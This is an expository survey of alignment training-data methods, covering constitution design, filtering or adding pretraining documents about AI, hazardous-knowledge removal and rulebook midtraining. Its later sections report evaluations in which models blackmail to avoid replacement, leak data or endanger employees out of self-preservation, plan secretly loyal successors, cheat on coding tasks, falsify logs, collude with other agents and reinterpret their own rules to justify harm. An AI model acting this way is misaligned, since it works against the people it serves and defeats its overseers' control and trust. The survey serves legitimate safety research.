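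They then used the general principle in reinforcement learning. When they added human data on helpfulness, the assistant was about as helpful as one trained with the original harmlessness principles, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power and survival. Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive as training went on. Both versions declined to take a position on almost all social and political questions.

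The general principle doesn't settle when to keep information confidential. Keeping a friend's diagnosis private is good for the friend, but revealing it might protect someone the friend could infect. Kundu and colleagues call it a potentially huge problem that the model has to interpret what is good for humanity, since its interpretation depends on its pretraining data and probably varies by language and era.

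### Principles from votes, preferences and failures

Developers can also take principles from other people's judgements. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that Kyrychenko and colleagues describe, a representative sample of Americans suggested rules for an AI system and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

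Voters favoured principles that few people would oppose, such as telling the truth and not bullying anyone. Two of the most disputed principles were one that puts individual liberty above collective welfare and one that puts the common good above individual rights. Selecting by agreement leaves both out, although a model most needs guidance on conflicts of this kind. For example, voters could easily approve a duty to keep secrets but might not agree on its exceptions.

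Inverse Constitutional AI starts from preference pairs and works backwards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles that lets a model $M$ reproduce the original choices $p_o$ as well as possible:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{|c| \le n} \; \text{agreement}\left(p_o,\, p_M(c)\right).$$

In their method, a language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The method clusters the proposals by embedding and keeps one at random from each cluster. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs. Principles are ranked by correct choices minus incorrect ones, and the top principles go into the constitution. For example, a principle with 40 right and 25 wrong (a net of 15) ranks above one with 12 right and 1 wrong (a net of 11).

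By default, the method also discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. For example, it would discard a principle about keeping secrets if only one pair in 20 involved a secret, however well the principle explained those pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. Most models already share the preferences in it, so the constitutions did not improve agreement. The researchers then reversed every choice to test whether the method could recover preferences the model did not share. With principles taken from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the choices in new pairs, compared with 27% when it picked the better answer without them. Performance fell sharply when the researchers did not test and filter the principles, so it was not enough for a principle to plausibly explain a single choice.

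Principles inferred from people's choices describe what those people rewarded, including things a developer may not want. A principle favouring overly long answers matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 73.4% in AlpacaEval. A good match does not show that people followed the principle, because several constitutions can explain the same choices equally well.

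*ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives principles from a model's failures. The researchers gave a model prompts meant to provoke bad answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked the unsatisfactory answers. GPT-4 then proposed specific principles to address what was wrong with them. The original model revised its answers under these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions and repeated the cycle. The paper reports improvements of up to 13.5% in harmlessness for Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

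This loop directs effort to the faults a model has. If an assistant already protects confidential medical information but reveals confidential business plans, new principles would cover business plans. But the loop can only correct faults that the prompts provoke and GPT-3.5-Turbo detects. After the first round of revisions, GPT-3.5-Turbo found no unsatisfactory answers, which could mean that the revisions were very good or that its standard was too low.

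### Weighted criteria from Claude's constitution

All these methods either include or exclude each principle. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) also give each principle a weight. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 329 criteria for scoring answers, such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback.

They kept 89 of the criteria. A criterion qualified if its scores varied enough in at least one of four test settings, or if the researchers planned to adjust its weight. They measured variation by entropy, which for a yes-or-no criterion that applies with probability $p$ is

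$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The threshold was the entropy at $p = 0.1$, about 0.47 bits. If an assistant revealed a secret in 2% of its answers, a yes-or-no criterion for revealing secrets would have an entropy of 0.14 bits and be excluded. Like the 10% rule in Inverse Constitutional AI, this threshold makes sense for estimating weights, because a criterion that rarely applies provides little data. But it is a poor guide to which criteria matter, since the worst things an assistant can do may also be among the rarest.

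The reward for an answer $y$ is the weighted sum of its scores $s_k$:

$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y).$$

To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues had each of three open models (12 to 20 billion parameters) rank candidate answers under the constitution, then fitted the weights that best predicted the rankings. They changed some of the weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned each model on those answers.

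The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight, a fault that would not have been visible from the constitution's text. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked models to rate the same piece of writing on a five-point scale, once after the user had praised it and once after the user had criticised it. Penalising sycophancy in the reward substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This held for arguments too, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

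Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, so the method lets a developer choose a balance but does not remove the trade-off. For the confidentiality goal, a developer could raise the weight on protecting private information and track how many harmless requests the model starts to refuse.

The criteria also limited what a model could learn from biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria picked up little. The criterion for discrimination measures whether the answer changes with the person's gender but not which gender benefits, so it cannot directly reward a stereotype.

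The tests covered only a few of the weights, and always by choosing among a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test of the criteria, because a model might find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. The developer also cannot control behaviour that no criterion covers.

### Who decides what is relevant

A developer who uses existing law still has to choose which laws to include. Delage and colleagues argue that laws express collective values in a clear and public form, but they chose the country, the branch of law and the 14 articles, and translated the articles into English themselves. A lawyer might have added the exceptions that allow a doctor to report abuse, because without them a model could treat every disclosure as a crime.

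Private companies have chosen most constitutions in use. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and one study found that a Claude model trained with Constitutional AI tended to favour Western views. Members of the public can help choose the principles instead, but they disagree with each other. Findeis and colleagues extracted a constitution from the choices of each of two groups of people, born in different regions. One group seemed to want short answers, while the other often wanted more detail, and each constitution predicted its own group's choices better than the other group's.

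IterAlign says that its method avoids the biases of a human author by leaving the choice of principles to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but these models have biases of their own from training.

### How wording changes a principle's effect

A model has to interpret the principles, whoever chooses them. Article 226-13 covers people who hold information through their work, so on a literal reading it would not stop an assistant from repeating gossip about a neighbour. *Statutory AI* partly overrides the text with a critique prompt that has the model check whether an answer could lead to a violation "even minimally". A model that reads the article narrowly would produce different training data from one that reads it broadly.

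On the reversed AlpacaEval data, GPT-4o followed principles that contradicted its usual preferences, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same constitutions, did no better than chance. Changing the model that applies a constitution may therefore change the constitution's effect, even if the text stays the same.

A vague principle can also seem to explain choices that have little to do with it. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, each with a principle and an answer that clearly fitted it better than the alternative. Llama 3 8B picked the intended answer 90.0% of the time, and still picked it 77.1% of the time when the researchers swapped in principles written for other test cases. They attribute this mostly to principles applying more widely than intended, which is reasonable, but it means that only about 13 percentage points of the model's accuracy depended on having the right principle.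 A developer can run the same check on a new constitution by measuring how often the choices change when an unrelated principle replaces the intended one.

Gaebler and colleagues tested each criterion for ambiguity by having GPT-5.4-mini score the same answers repeatedly. If the scores varied, or a spot check showed that they missed the intended behaviour, other models rewrote the criterion and tested it on new answers. Rewording was not enough for some criteria, such as sycophancy. Praise for a poem may be flattery or an honest opinion, and the answer alone does not show which. The grader therefore obtains a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how far the model's judgement has changed.

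## Adding and removing pretraining documents about AI and dangerous subjects

Constitutional AI is applied after pretraining, when the model has already learned from a huge amount of web text. Some of that text is about AI, including film plots in which computers turn on their crews, papers on deceptive models, and essays on how machines might escape control. A model later trained to act as an AI assistant may base its behavior on this material. Researchers call this concern self-fulfilling misalignment. Developers who share it can remove such documents from the pretraining data or outweigh them with better ones, but either way they need to decide which documents to remove or add.

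### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried both adding and removing documents about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the material about AI. One model got the ordinary data. Another got data from which a blocklist (a list of terms that rule a document out) had removed most of the text about AI. Two more got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs behave well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

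Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the other 1,503 came from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the first group, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

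| Pretraining and midtraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

Adding examples of good AI behavior improved alignment far more than removing examples of bad behavior. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained almost nothing about AIs in such situations.

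The rate fell just as sharply on the textbook questions, which had no documents about their scenarios, so the models were not simply repeating answers from such documents. But Claude wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about similar risks. The textbook set therefore tests new scenarios, but provides little evidence of how the model would act in a conversation or while using tools.

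The 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by choosing at random, or by always picking the first option, because Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Their unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of the gap between 45% and 31% could come from how the models handle multiple-choice questions rather than from what they learned about AI. The 9% is much harder to explain this way.

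### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 2.15 million conversations, then used DPO, the training on answer pairs described earlier. They also made versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions. In the last column, the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

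| Data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
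| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The benefit of the aligned documents survived post-training, but the benefit of filtering mostly did not. Documents added late in training changed the model more before post-training, but post-training undid more of that change. Without a system prompt, adding documents only during midtraining gave about half the improvement of adding them throughout training, and with the prompt it gave about four-fifths. Midtraining costs a fraction of what pretraining does, so a developer could still find this option attractive.

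Oddly, the model given documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, but they had no firm explanation. A full run takes about 20,000 processor-hours, so they trained each version only once.

The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. They also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. Ordinary methods can also get a similar result on these questions. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, open models of about the same size trained without these documents, scored 17.3%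 and 15.2% without a system prompt. They had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison is loose.

Documents seem to have worked much better when they were close to the test questions. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues used stories about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These lowered the misalignment rate much less than documents written around the test questions did. This may be partly because many of the tokens in the stories describe plot and scenery. But the result could also mean that the documents written around the test questions mainly taught the models how to answer questions of that type.

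### How a blocklist decides what is relevant

The blocklist has two rules. The first removes any document that contains the name of a fictional AI (such as HAL 9000 or Skynet), an AI company or an AI safety organisation, or a technical term such as "RLHF" or "transformer". The second removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word with negative associations, such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The two words can be anywhere in the text.

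Tice and colleagues wrote the list by hand and adjusted it using 529 documents they had labelled. They wanted it to catch all 230 labelled documents that described misaligned AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of documents that had passed.

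A rule like this removes plenty of harmless text. The removed documents included a report on a public discussion of military AI ethics, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on networking but has one remark about genocidal conflict between humans and a rival species. The word "transformer" alone could remove an article about power lines. The list also removes favourable and neutral text about AI, so the filtered model differs from the ordinary one in more than its exposure to bad examples.

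It is harder to tell which documents the blocklist wrongly keeps. It caught all 230 examples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because those examples guided its design. A story about a treacherous ship's computer would pass if it never used a listed word for the machine. Tice and colleagues think the list is unsuitable for production models. They chose it to answer a scientific question, for which keeping a bad document was worse than removing a good one.

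For the confidentiality goal, suppose a developer removes every document that contains both "secret" and "reveal". This would probably remove the story that praises a leak (E), but also the doctor's essay (D) and the article on professional secrecy (A), since both have to mention revealing secrets to discuss the duty to keep them.

### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment using the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models from 2025. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions.

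On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the aligned version behaved best and the misaligned one worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions behaved much better on these questions than Tice and colleagues' models had.

The pattern mostly disappeared in chat evaluations. OpenAI used seven, including tests of compliance with its Model Spec, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to blackmail somebody to avoid replacement. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five. The aligned version did better on the blackmail evaluation, while the misaligned version did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. On every chat evaluation, both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra documents.

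The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests. The aligned version was the best of the three at not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, but the worst on a task about verifying long documents.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
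| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Later training | Conversations and answer pairs, including safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
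| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Where they overlap, the two studies agree at least on the direction of the effect. They differ mainly because OpenAI also tested behaviour further from the documents. The larger effects that Tice and colleagues found might also have faded in such tests, which they did not run because their models were too weak to work as agents.

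OpenAI's researchers offer several explanations. The 340 million tokens of text may have been too few, although they were enough to separate the versions on the nearby questions, and Tice and colleagues got results late in training with 500 million, which is not far above that. The documents may have come too late. Reinforcement learning may have had a stronger influence, since scores on all the chat evaluations except blackmail improved as it went on. Fictional scenarios may be the wrong material, and the researchers suggest trying demonstrations of good behaviour or knowledge of a model's own spec instead.

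The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct more quickly in later training. That would explain why both sets of documents helped in chat. It would also mean that the topic of the documents had more effect than the behaviour they depict, which is the opposite of what the invented item E was meant to illustrate. The researchers also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests, in which case higher scores would not mean better conduct.

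### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering pretraining documents has a better record of keeping knowledge out of models than of preventing bad behavior. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts relevant to biological weapons, using harmless specialist questions as a proxy for dangerous ones. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Training such a model to refuse requests after pretraining gives little protection, because a short period of further training can undo it.

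Their filter also starts with a blocklist, but a language model wrote it. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics and then checked each term again, which left 6,178 terms. A term qualified only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a set of biology papers were in the sensitive ones. Documents with two or more listed terms went to a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, which judged the whole text. The blocklist and classifier together took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

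O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept documents flagged by the blocklist if the classifier cleared them.

| Measure | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
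| Sensitive biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing, which gives 25%. They also resisted retraining on sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as unfiltered models with the best available post-training safeguards could resist. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much for a determined attacker, though good dangerous data may be hard to get.

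The protection fails if the user supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both retrained and given such text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering appeared ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and that developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to compare results.

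Adding documents did not work for O'Brien and colleagues, who had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers with false facts and mixed the results into midtraining. Training on these often made the filtered models better at the test questions, perhaps because even false text about biology made them more familiar with the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removal works for biology but disappoints for conduct because precise facts come from a small number of documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot reconstruct them. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no special facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. They tested this on two small models from other researchers, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier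 to steer into bad behaviour with a few examples in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Discretion is a kind of conduct, so on this view a developer gains little by removing stories like E.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole text. If a 1,000-token article on cheese-making includes 50 tokens on food poisoning, a filter meant to remove medical knowledge must either discard 950 useful tokens or keep 50 unwanted ones.

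Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version of their method, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens.

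Labelling the tokens is the hard part, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford found features inside an existing language model that respond to medical content, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the labels to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted as medical, and then trained a much smaller classifier to label the rest of the corpus.

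They measured each method by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With the second version, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched one trained with about 1/30. Both methods reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance without noticeably harming performance outside biology and medicine, and both became more effective as models grew.

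Token filtering also made the model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising harm. The same method would not help a model keep secrets, because a friend's diagnosis and a public health notice use the same words.

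Rathi and Radford's classifier, like every filter in this section, identifies documents or tokens about a subject. They note that the filter should really target whatever text improves the unwanted ability, and that some of this text may contain no medical knowledge. They suggest filtering by estimated influence on that ability instead, which nobody has yet done at this scale as part of pretraining.

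### What a wrong decision costs

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. If a scorer gives a document a probability $p$ of being harmful, removing it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{loss}}}{c_{\text{loss}} + c_{\text{miss}}},$$

where $c_{\text{loss}}$ is the cost of removing a harmless document and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of keeping a harmful one. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105. If its scores were true probabilities, this would treat a miss as about 94 times as costly as a needless removal. They picked the number because it removed about 5% of the midtraining data, so nobody calculated that ratio, but it gives an idea of how lopsided removal usually is.

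The blocklist removed many documents needlessly. It found 98% of the sensitive documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. That proportion may have been even lower on the real pretraining corpus, because the blocklist removed 8.42% of documents there, while the classifier with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have removed 0.94%. The documents removed by mistake included an article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid and a report on oil prices. Yet scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A web corpus has plenty of other pages about basketball, so losing some of them has little effect on the model.

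However, the benchmarks would not detect every loss. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods, points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and filters built on language models can remove whole viewpoints.

Documents that a filter misses can weaken its effect, by an amount that depends on the subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small rise in the rate of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing far more text than necessary, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. *DETER* (2026) found that, for a model with about a billion parameters, training on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers undid the effect of filtering medical text. Actively training the model against medical text raised the number needed to 2.09 million. That is far less resistance than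 O'Brien and colleagues report, but *DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical papers in general, which is easier to recover than specialist facts. Training against flagged text also makes needless flags more harmful, because the model learns to suppress useful text instead of merely missing it.

Removing everything a filter considers unsafe may not stop a model from producing unsafe output. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a model trained only on images the filter considered safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. A stricter filter, which discarded another 14.7% of the images, reduced this only to 13.6%.

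When a developer adds documents instead of removing them, the more harmful mistake is the opposite one. Overlooking a good document does little harm, since a language model can write more, and Tice and colleagues paid only about $500 for a billion tokens. Including a bad one could do more harm, because the added set is small and often comes late in training, when each document has more effect. In their experiments, adding half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of pretraining changed the misalignment rate from 45% to either 1% or 74%, depending on which action the AIs in the documents took. A scorer that recognised only the topic would have given both sets the same score. OpenAI's results suggest that including bad documents might affect behaviour less in real conversations than on test questions, but a developer can hardly rely on that.

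For the confidentiality goal, a developer might therefore use the same scorer with two thresholds. A removal threshold of 0.05 would discard any document with more than a slight chance of encouraging leaks, including some like the doctor's essay. An addition threshold of 0.9 would limit midtraining additions to documents that almost certainly show discretion. The developer could put the doctor's essay back by hand.

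## Training on documents that explain a rulebook

A developer who cannot find enough documents like the doctor's essay can have a language model write them, based on a constitution or another rulebook. The developer chooses which parts of the rulebook the documents cover and what forms they take, then scores the drafts, rather than searching a pool of existing documents.

### From a rulebook to a corpus

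The first step is to split the rulebook into items. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable items and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197 to audit models' compliance. For training, each item becomes the subject of many documents.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in detail. The team, mostly from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, invented a charter that AI clerks use to assign crews to trading voyages. One of its seven clauses for choosing a crew rules out crews that have already made three voyages that week. The researchers drew 12 topics from the charter: one for each of these clauses, one for when no crew qualifies, and four on how the clauses fit together. Each topic had two versions, one that worked through a concrete case and one that only described the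 practice.

They then paired each of 36 settings, such as incident investigation, with each of 68 kinds of document, such as memos, oral histories and newspaper articles. A model planned two documents for each of the 2,448 combinations. Four models, including the one that made the plans, wrote the documents, and each model criticised and rewrote its own drafts once.

Scoring came last. A judge model checked that a document stated the rule correctly, covered its topic, reasoned correctly, added no criteria of its own and read like a natural text. A document had to pass all five checks. Simpler tests removed drafts that were very short, copied twelve words in a row from the rules, or nearly duplicated another draft. To measure duplication, the team used the Jaccard similarity

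$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-character strings in the two texts. If each text has 1,000 different strings and they share 900, the similarity is 900 / 1,100 = 0.82, which is above the cut-off of 0.72. About 81% of drafts survived in the main batches. Because the plan had already fixed each document's topic, the filter mostly checked accuracy.

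Baines and colleagues mixed the surviving documents with an equal amount of ordinary text for midtraining. They then trained on general instruction data, and finally on examples of the task itself. To write task examples, several other teams put the relevant rules in a model's system prompt, collect its replies, and delete the prompt before training, so that the new model learns to behave that way without the prompt.

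For the confidentiality goal, the item "do not repeat what somebody told you in confidence" could be the basis for a hospital newsletter about an assistant that withheld a patient's diagnosis from the patient's brother, and a forum post in which the brother complains.

### Model spec midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that example conversations often fit several lessons. An assistant that declines to repeat a diagnosis might be protecting a secret, avoiding medical subjects or distrusting the person who asks. Training the model on documents about the rulebook before the conversations can teach it which lesson the developer intends.

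In their demonstration, they fine-tuned two Llama models with eight billion parameters on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

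Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment approximately with six models and found a less consistent effect. Documents that praise affordability may simply make a model like affordable things, whatever the conversations teach. To isolate what the two kinds of training do together, they calculated

$$I = T_{11} - T_{10} - T_{01} + T_{00},$$

where $T$ is the strength of the preference, the first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. Suppose the preference is 0.40 with neither, 0.50 with documents alone, 0.42 with conversations alone and 0.65 with both. Then $I$ is 0.65 − 0.50 − 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.13.

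For Llama, $I$ was 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Across all twelve pairings of model and value, $I$ was positive in seven, though only marginally in one of them, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. In three models, the documents about America had more effect without the cheese conversations than with them.

Li and colleagues also tried a more serious goal. In their test, a model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and gets the chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a rulebook on self-preservation, which explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges without tools, quite unlike the test. These are the misalignment rates for two models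 with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 with the documents and 48% with conversations alone. For Qwen3, they measured 11% and 14%. The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and perhaps a small one to Qwen3.

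The benefit of the documents also depends on how many fine-tuning conversations follow them. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations contained no reasoning and a tenth as many when they did. But with many conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Each data point also came from a single training run.

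### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues compared three versions of a rulebook with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each one, and the third divided the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They generated the same amount of training text from each version. Models trained on text from the version with reasons or the version with subrules behaved better than those trained on text from the bare rules.

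Reasons had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. This happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3 with bare rules, 12% and 2% with subrules, and 2% and 0% with reasons. A model that has only learned "do not share private information" could justify sharing an email on the grounds that a message in a company inbox isn't private. That is harder to justify if the model has also learned that the rule protects the person who confided something.

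A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons for rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model on three constitutions that shared five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to be pro-American.

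When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America, so they had learned the reasons. But after further training that rewarded harmful answers, the three models differed little in how often they gave such answers or gave arguments for not following the rule against harm. None did consistently better than the others on tests of misalignment or honesty.

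The reasons in the two studies were very different. In the third constitution, the model avoids causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That gives the model a motive but does little to help it decide whether a particular request is harmful. Khursheed and colleagues also tested their models under rewards for breaking the rules, while Li and colleagues did not, and they trained only one model on each constitution. The result counts against the idea that any justification will do, but a good explanation of a rule's purpose may still help.

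### Training data that resembles the test

If training data is relevant when it resembles the test, the best data for passing the test should be examples similar to it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Claude could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

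The researchers had Claude generate similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Almost any similarity score would have ranked these transcripts at the top of a pool, yet they had little effect:

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
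| Test-like scenarios with better replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The judge that filtered the first set checked only that the assistant had not misbehaved when tempted. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

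The researchers got the better replies by temporarily adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to act openly and respect established rules. The assistant passed up the chance to misbehave in both sets of replies, but in the better set it also explained why that was right by discussing its ethical obligations.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only helps them think it through. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains what a bad automated response could do, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

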